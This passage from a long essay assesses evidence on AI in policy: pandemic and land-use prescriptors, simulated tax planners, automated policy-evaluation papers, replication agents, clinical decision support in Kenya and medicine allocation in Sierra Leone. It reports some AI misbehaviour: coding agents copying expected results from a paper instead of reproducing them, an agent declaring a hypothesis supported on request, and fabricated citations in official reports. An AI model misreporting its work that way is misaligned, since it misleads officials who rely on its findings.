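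The method's most impressive success came in March 2021, when India had few cases. The predictor forecast a huge surge unless the government tightened its restrictions, and the surge came. The predictor had data on the delta variant's spread in other countries, but at the end of that year it missed the omicron variant, which spread everywhere at once and so left no earlier examples to learn from. The developers believe that India could have avoided much of its surge by following the recommendations, though their evidence for this is their own model. The warning was more valuable than the recommendations, because any epidemiologist who believed it would have recommended tighter restrictions too.

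Cognizant also sponsored the XPRIZE Pandemic Response Challenge, a $500,000 competition that ran from November 2020 to March 2021. About 100 teams built predictors, and 50 finalists went on to build prescriptors. Teams from Valencia in Spain and from Slovenia won. The Valencian team didn't use evolution. The restrictions could combine in 7,776,000 ways, so the team estimated the results of about 55,000 combinations and used the best to build up to ten plans for each country or region. The judges scored every team's plans with the same standard predictor. The Valencian team acknowledged in *Open Data Science to Fight COVID-19* (2022) that it couldn't check its prescriptor against real outcomes, because no government had followed its plans.

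Miikkulainen's group later used the competition entries as the starting population for another search. A poor plan may contain one good measure, which the search can combine with parts of other plans. According to the developers' slides, AI for Good's *Pandemic Resilience Use Case* (2021), the resulting plans were better than both the original entries and the plans from a search that started from nothing. This is a promising way to use AI because the computer does the tedious work of combining many people's ideas.

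### What Valencia and Iceland used

Valencia is the best-documented case of a government using these models. The computer scientist Nuria Oliver led a team of more than 20 researchers who advised the region's president from March 2020. *How Valencia crushed Covid with AI* (Marx, 2021) reports that the team's model forecast the exact day in January 2021 when infections would begin to fall, and came within one percentage point of the total number of cases. Hospitals used the forecast to prepare enough beds. A judge approved a curfew and restaurant closures after seeing the team's data.

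The forecast helped Valencia cope with the wave but didn't prevent it, so "crushed" is too strong. Daily infections there rose from 1,450 in late December to more than 8,000 a month later, and for two weeks the region had the highest infection rate in Europe outside a few parts of Portugal.

There is much less evidence that Valencia used the prescriptor. The competition's organisers, on XPRIZE's *Pandemic Response Challenge* page, credit the team with giving decision makers the best prescriptor models. But the team's paper lists developing the prescriptor within the Valencian government as future work. Oliver (2022), in *Data Science for Social Good*, describes four areas of work for the government, none of which is the prescriptor: analysing people's movements from phone data, modelling the epidemic, forecasting the load on hospitals and surveying the public.

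The team's MIT Solve funding application, *Scaling the ValenciaIA4COVID Pandemic Decision-Support Platform (DSP)*, made the bolder claim that Valencia was one of the Spanish regions that had handled the pandemic best, with 35 infections per 100,000 people at the time against 341 in Madrid. A few months earlier, the same comparison would have made Valencia look terrible, so figures from a single date are weak evidence of whether the models helped.

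According to UT Austin, Icelandic officials asked Miikkulainen's team in the summer of 2021 for recommendations on opening schools that autumn, and the advice helped them set effective policies. There is some independent support for this. In *COVID-19 in Iceland*, Aspelund (2021), a doctor at the country's Directorate of Health, wrote around the middle of that year that statisticians were using a model to project the effects of restrictions. She called the model Finnish, but her reference leads to Cognizant's website.

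The advice probably didn't change Iceland's main decision, because Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden also opened their schools that autumn. Rotevatn and colleagues, who include Aspelund, explain that all five countries did so because most adults had been vaccinated, infections were low and children rarely became seriously ill. The advice could still have affected the details. For example, only Iceland recommended some distancing for older pupils, though nothing shows that the idea came from the model.

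### Income tax

Good tax policies are harder to search for than good land-use plans because people change their behaviour in response to taxes. The best-known attempt is the AI Economist, which Zheng and colleagues published in 2022. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes how its simulated workers try to do as well as they can after tax, while a simulated planner sets tax rates to maximise the whole society's welfare. Both use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and repeats those that earn a higher score.

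Training is unstable when the workers and the planner learn at the same time. The workers can't learn how to respond to taxes that keep changing, and the planner gets no reliable signal of whether a tax works while the workers are still learning. Zheng and colleagues therefore trained the workers under random taxes before the planner started to learn.

They tested the system against a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez for the best marginal tax rate, which is the tax on the next dollar that someone earns:

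T′(z) = (1 − G) / (1 − G + a × e)

Here z is income, and G is how much society values an extra dollar for people who earn more than z, compared with an extra dollar for the average person. The number a describes how quickly high incomes become rare, and e measures how much people's income falls when the tax on it rises. If a is 1.5, e is 0.25 and G is 0.2, the best rate is 0.8 / 1.175, or 68%. If G is 0.5 instead, the best rate falls to 57%, only because society places more value on extra income for the rich.

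In a simple economy where the formula gives the right answer, the AI Economist found almost the same tax rates, which is good evidence that its search works. In a more complicated economy, some workers specialised in gathering materials and others in building, and highly skilled workers shifted income over time to avoid tax. There the AI Economist found tax schedules that the formula doesn't produce. Whether they are better depends on how one measures welfare, and on the assumption that people respond only in ways the simulation allows, although real taxpayers can also move abroad, hire accountants or vote the government out.

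More recent systems use LLMs to make the simulated people more realistic. *TaxAgent* (2025) replaces fixed rules for how taxpayers behave with LLM agents, and adjusts tax rates in response. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulates 100 workers with incomes and backgrounds based on American census data. One is a 32-year-old who runs a technology start-up and feels that higher taxes punish success. Another LLM sets the rates for seven income brackets, and in some experiments the workers can vote to replace it.

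Karten and colleagues say in their abstract that the planner improved welfare compared with Saez's rates, but in their list of contributions they claim only similar welfare. Their welfare measure divides each worker's well-being by income before tax, so someone who earns $20,000 counts ten times as much as someone who earns $200,000. Many people would agree with giving the poor more weight, but not this much more. The LLM workers may also be less realistic than they seem, because an LLM's training text contains a lot of what people say about taxes and much less about how many hours they work after a tax rise.

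### Has any of these policies worked in the real world?

None of the land-use, pandemic or tax projects has produced a policy that experts had overlooked and that then worked better than the alternatives in the real world. Valencia comes closest, but its government used forecasts rather than recommended policies. The evidence that AI has found policies that surprise experts is also weak. Some of the land-use results surprised the researchers, but most of them are computer scientists, and the same results might not have surprised a forester or an agricultural economist.

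The search programs are small by the standards of late 2026. Each land-use prescriptor has 16 units in its middle layer, and Karten and colleagues used an LLM far weaker than today's best. More capable AI could search better and might also build more accurate predictors. But better search alone would find policies with higher scores from the same predictor, and would probably exploit more of the predictor's mistakes.

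These results neither prove nor refute the optimists' first premise, because none of these projects ran a trial that could settle it. A government could ask its planners to write down how they would spend a fixed budget for new forest in each district. It could then randomly assign half the districts to follow the computer's plans instead, and compare tree cover, harvests and farmers' incomes after several years. This would show whether the computer's plans contained good ideas that the planners had overlooked.

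## Can AI tell which policies work?

A search program can propose thousands of plans for forests, schools or taxes, but a government needs to know what a plan would do before spending money on it. For example, a ministry that can afford only one of three programmes to lower child deaths needs an estimate of how many deaths each would prevent, and making that estimate takes different skills from thinking of the programmes. According to the catalogue entry *Project APE* (2026), the Social Catalyst Lab, a group of economists at the University of Zurich, believes that most policies, "probably millions of them globally", are never rigorously evaluated.

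An evaluation can take skilled people months or years, and by then the minister who ordered the programme may have left the post. Governments also tend to introduce a policy everywhere at once, which leaves no comparison group. If AI could evaluate policies cheaply, it would mostly help governments choose among policies they already know.

### Difference-in-differences

Randomised trials are the most reliable way to measure a policy's effect. Most policies didn't begin as trials, though, so economists look for useful comparisons in existing data. One standard method is difference-in-differences. Suppose one province makes clinic visits free and its neighbour doesn't.

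| Child deaths per 1,000 births | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Province with free visits | 60 | 45 | −15 |
| Neighbouring province | 50 | 42 | −8 |

Deaths per 1,000 births fell by 15 in the first province and by 8 in the neighboring province, where visits still cost money. The estimated effect of free visits is the difference, 15 − 8 = 7 fewer deaths per 1,000 births.

The subtraction is easy, but it rests on an assumption that is hard to check, that deaths would have fallen by 8 in both provinces without free visits. Economists call this parallel trends. If the first province made visits free because of a measles outbreak, deaths there might have fallen by more than 8 anyway once the outbreak ended, and 7 would overstate the policy's effect. Nobody can prove the assumption, because nobody can observe what would have happened in the province without the policy. A researcher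 can check whether deaths in the two provinces moved together in earlier years, but would also need to know about the outbreak.

### Project APE

The economist David Yanagizawa-Drott launched Project APE (Autonomous Policy Evaluation) at the Social Catalyst Lab to see whether AI agents can do all of this by themselves. Social Catalyst Lab's *Project APE* describes the process, in which an agent built on Anthropic's Claude does most of the work:

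1. The agent thinks of policy questions, and other AI models rank them.
2. It downloads real data from public sources. If it can't get the data, it has to switch to another question and not make anything up.
3. It writes and runs the statistical code.
4. It drafts a paper, then revises it after other models have reviewed the theory, charts and prose and written referee reports like those of a journal.

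Eleven models from seven companies do the ranking, reviewing and checking, so that no model marks its own work. The project also scans the code for fabricated data and reruns it to see if the results match. In February 2026, people could still choose the policy area and statistical method for each paper, according to Big Muddy Blog's *An end to end AI pipeline for policy evaluation papers* (2026). The project had 264 papers then and about 1,000 by mid-April.

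Every AI paper competes in a tournament against other AI papers and recent articles from two leading journals, the *American Economic Review* and the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy*. A judge compares two papers without being told which papers AI wrote, then compares them again in the opposite order, in case it favours whichever comes first. In February the AI papers won 3.5% of their matches against human papers. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (Li, 2026) reports that human papers were winning 82.9% of these matches by April, which leaves about 17% for the AI papers.

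The apparent fivefold improvement in two months may partly reflect a change of judge. The judge is an AI model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash in February and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite by April, and a more lenient one would have raised the win rate even if the papers were no better. The standard is also very high, since these journals reject the great majority of what economists send them. The more serious problem for a government is that a judge can't establish whether a paper's estimate is true just by reading the paper. The Lab warns that nobody has peer-reviewed the papers and that they "should not be used for evidence-based policy making".

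Li tried to work out why the AI papers lose. Two language models trained on journals' decisions rated a short summary of each paper's idea, and gave the human papers an average 47% chance of being exceptional, against 16.5% for the AI papers. The gap in execution was smaller. The model that judges the tournament scored the human papers 4.38 out of 5 and the AI papers 3.84. Only 7 of 912 AI papers beat the median human paper on both measures. The ratings of ideas are rough, because the two models were trained mainly on management research, not economics.

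A question doesn't have to be original to be useful to a ministry, which might want to know, for example, whether free clinic visits reduced child deaths. Li's other finding is more worrying for policy. The AI papers were as thorough as the human ones at repeating an analysis under different assumptions, but they were weakest at explaining why a policy had its effect and whether it would work elsewhere, which a government needs to know if it wants to copy its neighbour's programme.

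### Familiar subjects and a favourite method

AI agents might do better on subjects that economists have already written a lot about, because the agents' training data would contain more examples to follow. *Following the Crowd* (Zampa, 2026) tested this by comparing the abstract of each APE paper with 1.67 million other economics abstracts and measuring how many were closely similar. AI papers in more crowded areas did better. A one-standard-deviation increase in crowding went with a score 45 points higher on the Elo scale, which is also used to rank chess players. For human papers, the difference was 11 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

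The AI judge may simply prefer familiar subjects. Zampa replies that such a preference should have helped the human papers too. But the tournament has only 41 usable human papers, and the margin of error on their figure runs from −34 to +56, so they could have had the same advantage as the AI papers. The effect is small compared with the average 480-point gap between human and AI papers. If it is real, however, it is a problem, because the policies nobody has evaluated are probably concentrated in countries and subjects that economists have neglected.

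The agents also rely heavily on difference-in-differences. *AI One-Shot Papers* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) found that nearly 74% of APE papers mentioned the method at least three times, compared with about 35% of working papers in a leading American series. The economist worries that the method looks mechanical but takes a lot of judgement to use well. An agent can do the subtraction correctly without knowing about the measles. Some of this reliance may come from people, who could choose the method when they set up a paper. Some may also come from the project's design. Li points out that an agent told to look for policy changes will mostly find questions that suit this method.

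### An experiment on checking research

AI could also check existing evaluations. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of this, run in 2024 with 288 researchers in 103 teams. Each team had seven hours with a published social science paper, its data and its code to reproduce a few of the results, look for errors in the code and suggest further tests. Some teams worked without AI, and some could use ChatGPT as they liked. People in the AI-led teams weren't allowed to read the paper, data or code, and had to pass everything to ChatGPT.

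| | People only | People with ChatGPT | Led by ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average time taken to reproduce them | 82 minutes | 93 minutes | 180 minutes |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

Teams with ChatGPT found fewer than half as many major errors (those that could affect the paper's conclusions) as teams without it. The differences in minor errors could easily be due to chance. People may have looked less carefully because they expected ChatGPT to notice problems. But the teams that used ChatGPT least found no more errors than those that used it most, and if anything fewer, though there were too few teams to be sure.

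People weren't very good at this either. On average, the teams missed about 85% of the errors that the organisers already knew were in some of the papers. Nobody paid the participants or rewarded them for finding more, so a professional auditor might do better. Still, the standard AI has to reach here is lower than the 94% suggests.

### What later models can do

The teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now very old. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) tested two newer agents, working without human help, on 221 tasks from 54 papers. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, got 93% right. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, got 62%, partly because it couldn't get the old code to run for 18% of the tasks. It got about three quarters of the rest right. Except for ten tasks with missing data or code, the researchers had chosen only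 results they could reproduce themselves, as Brodeur's team had.

Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) gave agents the harder task of rewriting the analysis code of 48 papers. The effects found by the best three agents had the same direction as in the original paper more than 85% of the time and fell within the original margin of error more than 70% of the time.

Rerunning a published analysis is therefore close to a solved problem, but a successful rerun doesn't show that the analysis is right, because code with a mistake in it will reproduce the same wrong answer. There is much less evidence on how well AI finds such mistakes. The blog post *Can AI do replications?* describes a paper on patents whose code calculated changes over time without first sorting the data by city, so it could subtract one city's figure from another's. GPT-5.4 found the error after four minutes of thinking,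 and also questioned one of the paper's main assumptions. We can't tell from a single paper how often an AI system would miss such errors, but most of Brodeur's AI-led teams failed to find major errors of this kind.

In the ten impossible tasks, both agents always recognised that they couldn't reproduce the result when they had only the incomplete files. When Alizadeh and colleagues also gave them the published paper, Claude Code recognised this only 63% of the time and Codex 90%. In the other cases, they tended to copy the expected number from the paper. A ministry that uses AI to check a contractor's evaluation should therefore have it run the analysis before giving it the contractor's conclusions.

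### The same numbers with a different verdict

Several of the same researchers then tested agents that had to design the analysis themselves. In an earlier project, 73 teams of social scientists had used identical data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, and their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave the same question to Claude Code and Codex 20 times each. The agents tried many different methods, and most of their estimates were close to those of the human teams. The most common result for both the agents and the human teams was no clear effect.

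The researchers then asked the agents to take the view of someone opposed to immigration. This changed which methods the agents used but not their overall estimates or conclusions. The human researchers' prior views, by contrast, were associated with what they reported.

A blunter instruction, to look for findings that supported the hypothesis, raised the share of runs in which Claude Code declared it supported from 10% to 90%, although the estimates hardly changed. A careful analyst decides beforehand what will count as support, for example that four out of six estimates must be negative and statistically significant. Claude Code mostly left out such a rule. Its reports would have misled an official who read only the conclusion, even though the tables were sound. Officials who already want a policy could easily give this kind of instruction without noticing, by asking for "the evidence that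 our programme works".

Serafin Grundl also found that AI agents and economists produced similar median estimates when they worked on the same tasks, though the economists produced more extreme values. AI reviewers ranked the human work last, according to Marginal Revolution's *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists* (2026). In the APE tournament, by contrast, humans usually win. One plausible reason for the difference is that Grundl's agents didn't have to choose the question, the step where Li found the largest gap. Another is that APE's human papers had already passed review at top journals. Both comparisons rely on AI judges, so a panel of economists might rank the work differently.

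### Predicting a trial before running it

Predicting what a trial will find would be even cheaper. Luke Hewitt and colleagues tried this in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024). They gave GPT-4 the materials from 70 American survey experiments and used it to predict how people would respond. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the 476 measured effects, where 1 would be perfect. The correlation was just as high for experiments that were still unpublished when GPT-4 was trained, so it can't simply be the result of memorized answers.

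This is impressive, but it is further from policy evaluation than it sounds. A survey experiment typically shows people a message and asks for their opinion a few minutes later, whereas the effect of free clinic visits depends on what families and nurses do, and how budgets change, over several years. A high correlation also doesn't mean that the predicted effect sizes are right. If a model predicted every effect to be twice its true size, the correlation would still be 1. Such predictions could help a ministry decide which five of fifty leaflets to test, but they are a poor basis for deciding whether a programme is worth its cost.

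### Finding evidence, and inventing it

Often somebody has already evaluated a policy, and officials only need to find the study. Tools such as Policy Atlas, from the British innovation charity Nesta, are meant to help. Summarising a whole field correctly is harder. Princeton's *SciConBench* compares AI-written conclusions about health questions with Cochrane reviews, in which experts combine all the good studies on a treatment. A high proportion of the AI conclusions contradicted the experts' review on at least one fact. Some of those facts may be minor, but a wrong dose or age group could matter a great deal to a health ministry.

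LLMs can also cite studies that don't exist, and such references have reached official reports. In May 2025 the US government published the *Make America Healthy Again* report on chronic disease in children. The news site NOTUS found that seven of the studies it cited did not exist. Katherine Keyes, an epidemiologist, said she had not written a paper listed under her name. The *Washington Post* then found that some of the report's web links contained traces that OpenAI's software leaves behind. The White House blamed "formatting issues" and the government replaced the report with a corrected version. The government did not confirm that AI had produced the false references.

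There is firmer evidence of AI use in a case from Australia. The consulting firm Deloitte charged the government about A$440,000 for a review of a computer system that helps to penalise welfare recipients who miss their obligations. Christopher Rudge, a legal scholar at the University of Sydney, noticed that the review cited works that didn't exist, and it contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. In a corrected version, which the government published in October 2025, Deloitte disclosed that it had used GPT-4o. The firm agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The government department said the review's substance and recommendations had not changed.

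False references are among the easiest errors to catch, since anyone can look up a title in a minute. In both cases, outsiders found them only after publication, which suggests nobody had checked the sources. An unsorted column of data or a missing decision rule would have been much harder to notice.

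## Does AI improve health care in poor countries?

Health care is one of the few fields in which researchers have tested AI on thousands of people in poor countries. The best evidence comes from using AI to check clinicians' work in Kenya and to divide up scarce medicines in Sierra Leone. Both uses probably improved care, but researchers have not yet shown that either makes people healthier.

### A second pair of eyes in Kenya

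Many Kenyan patients see a clinical officer rather than a doctor. Clinical officers study for three years and treat almost everything, often with no specialist to ask. Penda Health, which runs 16 low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi, employs more than 100 of them, and they handle about 400,000 visits a year.

In early 2025 Penda introduced a version of a tool called AI Consult that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to look for mistakes while the patient is still in the clinic. Clinical officers type symptoms, tests, diagnoses and prescriptions into an electronic record as usual. Whenever they finish a section, the software sends it to the model along with a summary of Kenyan guidelines, and a coloured signal appears about three seconds later. Green means no problem, and yellow marks advice that the officer can open or ignore. Red opens a warning that the officer must acknowledge but need not act on.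 An earlier version required clinicians to click a button for advice, which they did in only about 60% of visits.

WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* describes how an AI tool helped Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, detect a heart defect in a four-month-old boy. She thought he had a cold, but a yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a sound that turned out to come from the defect, and said the boy would otherwise "have just gone home."

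### Fewer mistakes on paper

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 Penda clinics. Penda gave an AI decision-support tool to a random half of the clinicians at each clinic. Independent doctors who did not know which clinicians had used AI reviewed the notes from 5,666 visits for errors. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

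These reductions are large because errors were common. By the study's estimate, the tool prevented one treatment error in every 14 visits, which implies that the doctors found such errors in about 57% of visits without AI and 49% with it.

OpenAI paid for the study, helped to write it and chose the doctors who did the marking. Those doctors saw only the notes, which is a more basic problem. The tool prompts clinicians for missing details, and by the end of the study those who used it were writing about 600 characters a visit, compared with 490 for the others. Some of their apparent improvement may therefore come from recording good care more fully. The doctors also agreed only modestly with each other about which visits contained an error.

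The benefit depended on persuading clinicians to use the tool. In the first month, they often left red alerts unresolved, and treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could easily be chance. Penda then appointed enthusiastic colleagues as coaches and showed clinicians how their response to alerts compared with that of their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool. It stayed at about 40% among the others, for whom the software recorded alerts but didn't display them.

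### No clear benefit for patients

Four days after that study ended, a randomised trial of the same tool began at all 16 clinics. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers, 52 with the tool and 51 without. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in designing or analysing the trial.

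The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Research assistants phoned the patients, and a panel of Kenyan family doctors judged each reported event without knowing whether the clinician had used AI.

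| | First study | Randomised trial |
|---|---|---|
| Encouragement to use the tool | Coaching and comparison with colleagues | No extra incentives |
| Quality of notes and decisions | 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors | Better notes, diagnoses and treatment plans |
| How patients did with AI | 3.8% did not feel better after about a week | 2.2% had a treatment failure within two weeks |
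| How patients did without AI | 4.3% | 2.0% |

The two studies disagree less than their headlines suggest. Both found better decisions on paper, and neither found a statistically significant difference in patients' health. The first study reached only about 40% of patients by telephone, so its evidence on health is particularly weak.

The trial may also have underestimated the tool's effect. During the first study, the share of visits that began with a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with AI, which suggests they were learning to avoid common mistakes. Some may have been in the trial's comparison group a few days later and kept those habits.

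### How the adjusted result can point the other way

Treatment failure was slightly more common with AI (102 of 4,693 patients) than without it (94 of 4,654), giving an unadjusted odds ratio of 1.08. But the trial's main result is an adjusted odds ratio of 0.77. The odds of failure are the number of patients whose treatment failed divided by the number whose treatment did not, and an odds ratio below 1 means the odds were lower with AI.

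The adjustment accounts for which clinic each patient visited and which clinical officer they saw. This matters because the trial randomised clinical officers, not patients, and some clinics had far more patients in one group than the other. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with AI and 401 saw one without. At the Pipeline clinic, 90 saw an officer with AI and 585 saw one without.

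An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result:

| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 30 of 500 (6%) | 75 of 1,500 (5%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 30 of 1,500 (2%) | 5 of 500 (1%) |
| Both clinics | 60 of 2,000 (3%) | 80 of 2,000 (4%) |

The AI group does better at each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients are at the clinic where failure is more common. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Something similar probably happened in Kenya, and the adjusted figure is fairer because it mostly compares patients at the same clinic.

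The adjusted result still doesn't show a benefit. The 95% confidence interval, a range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the tool could have cut the odds of treatment failure by 45%, raised them by 8% or made no difference. In absolute terms, the estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. The "23% decrease in treatment failures" that WEMU reported is a decrease in the adjusted odds, and the actual number of failures was higher with AI.

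The trial was too small to settle the question. Agweyu and colleagues had planned it to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%, but few medical interventions halve that rate. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's senior researchers, told WEMU that detecting a meaningful difference would require about 139,000 people.

### Why better plans may not make patients healthier

The most obvious explanation is that most people who visit a clinic with a cough or a fever will recover whatever the clinician does, as Alastair Denniston, another of the researchers, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. The tool can also prevent harm that a two-week trial would miss, such as a stroke that untreated high blood pressure may cause years later.

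The tool may have improved the notes more than the care. The panel rated treatment plans as better with AI, but the trial found no clear improvement in specific decisions that it checked separately. Clinicians with the tool were no better at prescribing antibiotics for fever, giving malaria drugs only to patients who had tested positive, or diagnosing high blood pressure. They recognised malnutrition in 38% of the young children assessed for it, compared with 36% without AI. Some of these comparisons involved fewer than 200 patients in each group, so they could have missed a real improvement.

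A benefit was also hard to show at Penda because an older, rule-based computer system had already helped raise its compliance with guidelines from 40% to over 90%. Clinics with lower standards may benefit more, but they may also lack the electronic records and coaching that made the tool work.

Running the model cost four cents a patient, while spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents. But the four cents doesn't include computers, software or training.

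### Clinicians ignored a lot of good advice

Agweyu and colleagues also had experts review 1,000 of the tool's red alerts. The experts rated 49.4% of the advice as definitely safe and appropriate, 42.4% as mostly so, 4.0% as neutral, 3.1% as somewhat unsafe or inappropriate and 1.1% as unsafe and inappropriate.

Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought that 71.6% of these responses were unjustified. In at least 48.4% of cases, therefore, the clinician followed some or all of the advice and the experts still thought the response was unjustified. Following only part of a good alert's advice can leave the patient without the right test or drug.

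Clinicians here gave good advice too little weight more often than they showed automation bias, the over-reliance on AI that people often worry about. Letting a person overrule the AI doesn't automatically combine the strengths of both.

The problem may be smaller than the 71.6% suggests, because the experts judged from records while the clinicians had met the patients. A drug might have been out of stock, or a patient might have refused a test. In the first study's survey, clinicians complained that the tool suggested medicines they didn't have. One said it advised against injections even when the notes said that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep pills down. Njeri finds the advice useful about half the time and rarely wrong.

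Even a small share of bad advice can affect many people. If a third of Penda's yearly visits produced a red alert and 4.2% of those alerts were unsafe or inappropriate, clinicians would see about 5,600 bad alerts a year. They therefore need to follow more of the alerts, but not all of them. Coaching that rewards clinicians only for clearing red alerts could encourage them to follow the bad ones too, or to reword their notes until the warning disappears.

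### Horizon1000

A much larger programme is now taking similar tools to public health systems. OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* (2026) announced that the company and the Gates Foundation would commit $50 million in funding, technology and support. They aim to reach 1,000 African clinics and the communities around them by 2028, starting in Rwanda. *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa* (Adegoke, 2026) reports that Rwanda has one health worker per 1,000 people, a quarter of the recommended level. The tools are meant to help with paperwork, guidelines and deciding which patients need a referral.

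A programme to bring AI-powered technology to clinics in African countries was due to start with more than 50 in Rwanda, according to CIO Insider's *Rwanda to Test AI-Powered Technology in Clinics* (2026). The Korea Times' *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality, pledges $1 bil. for access* (2026) reported that in September the programme was still a pilot in Rwanda, with other African countries to follow soon. No results seem to have been published yet.

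The budget works out at $50,000 a clinic. An average Penda clinic has about 25,000 visits a year, so at four cents a visit the model would cost about $1,000 a year. Most of the expense is likely to be for things other than the model. Adegoke points out that clinics need reliable electricity and internet, and that earlier technology projects in developing countries struggled once the initial funding ran out. Language is another obstacle. Almost all Rwandans speak Kinyarwanda, and Audace Niyonkuru, who runs a Rwandan AI company, said in Africanews' *Rwanda to test AI powered technology in clinics* (2026) that tools that don't work in the language would be a serious barrier to care.

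We can learn little from the Kenyan trial about how this will go. Rwandan public clinics may have more errors to prevent, and today's models are far better than GPT-4o. But Penda had used electronic records since 2017 and had spent months adjusting its tool to local practice.

### Sending medicines where patients need them

Good medical advice doesn't help a patient if the clinic has run out of the medicine. Since 2010 Sierra Leone has promised free care to pregnant women and children under five, but some clinics run out of medicines while others have too much. Donors supply most of the medicines, and deliveries come once a quarter. *Improving Access to Essential Medicines in Sierra Leone via Machine Learning* describes a system that Chung, Bayoh and colleagues built with the government to divide the national stock more sensibly. It replaced a spreadsheet whose estimates district managers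 often changed by hand because they had little trust in them.

The system first has to forecast how much of each medicine every clinic will need. This is difficult because each clinic has, on average, only 28 reliable past records for each medicine. The records also show how much a clinic gave out, which is less than patients needed if the medicine ran out. The team therefore leaves out periods when a clinic had none left, and trains one model on many clinics and related medicines. Forecasts for a clinic with few records can then draw on patterns, such as seasonal demand, in other clinics' records.

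The poorest clinics often keep the worst records, so a model trained only on good data could serve them badly. For these clinics, the system adjusts its forecast towards a simpler estimate, which uses census and satellite data to work out how many women and children live within reach.

The third and most unusual part of the design is the team's training method, decision-aware learning, which gives more weight to clinics that are likely to run short. Ordinary forecasting treats an error of 50 doses as equally bad everywhere. But underestimating a clinic's needs by 50 doses harms nobody if it already has 500 to spare, whereas a clinic with empty shelves could have to turn 50 patients away. Forecasts made with decision-aware learning may be less accurate on average, but they are more accurate where accuracy changes how many patients get treated.

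The system then chooses the division of each medicine that minimises the expected shortage:

minimise E[ Σ max(Dᵢ − xᵢ, 0) ]

Dᵢ is the number of doses that patients at clinic i will need, and xᵢ is the number the clinic will have. E is the average over the forecast's possible levels of demand. Suppose there are 100 doses for two clinics. One will certainly need 60, and the other is equally likely to need 20 or 80. Splitting the doses evenly leaves an average of 25 patients without treatment. Sending 60 to the first clinic and 40 to the second reduces this to 20.

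Officials review the plan before anything leaves the warehouse and can override it, but they have rarely changed much. Compliance with the system's plan was between 89% and 100% in the first districts, and after the national rollout every district reported full compliance. This may mean that the plans were good, or that officials had stopped checking them closely. Although the system is meant only to support officials' decisions, it may be close to making those decisions itself.

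### What the 19% means

In May 2023 the government introduced the system in 5 of its 16 districts, which it chose using a randomised schedule. The researchers compared 312 clinics there with 746 elsewhere, using a version of difference-in-differences that gives more weight to clinics whose earlier trends matched those in the five districts. They estimated that consumption of the medicines rose by 19%, with no increase in supply. The government then extended the system nationwide. It costs $30 a month to run and needs no extra staff.

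The rise was larger at clinics that had often run out before, many of which serve poorer and more remote people. *Transforming Health Care Logistics With Low Cost AI*, Knowledge at Wharton's account of the version published in *Nature* in 2026, reports a 32% rise at these clinics. The earlier draft by Chung and colleagues reported 44%.

This is stronger evidence than most government AI projects produce, because the districts were chosen partly by chance and a standard difference-in-differences analysis produced a similar estimate of 21%. But five districts is few, and the main comparison covers only one quarter, so a local outbreak or a late delivery in one or two districts could have affected the result. The number of clinics that ran out of medicines also fell, but that drop could be due to chance. The researchers didn't expect a large change there, because the system is designed to treat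 as many patients as possible rather than to keep every clinic stocked.

The 19% rise may not mean 19% more medicine, because the draft describes measuring each clinic's consumption by how many standard deviations it was above or below the average. Suppose the average clinic gives out 100 doses and the standard deviation is also 100. A clinic that gives out 150 doses scores 0.5. Raising its score by 19% takes it to 0.595, or 159.5 doses, which is only 6% more medicine. If the published estimate uses the same scale, the true increase in doses may be well below 19%.

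The amount of medicine consumed is an imperfect measure of health. A dose that stops a mother bleeding to death counts the same as a malaria pill for a child who doesn't have malaria. Clinics with more stock may also hand out medicines more freely. Still, more women and children probably got medicines that would otherwise have expired in a storeroom. This very likely did them some good, but nobody has yet shown how many lives it saved.

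### New drugs

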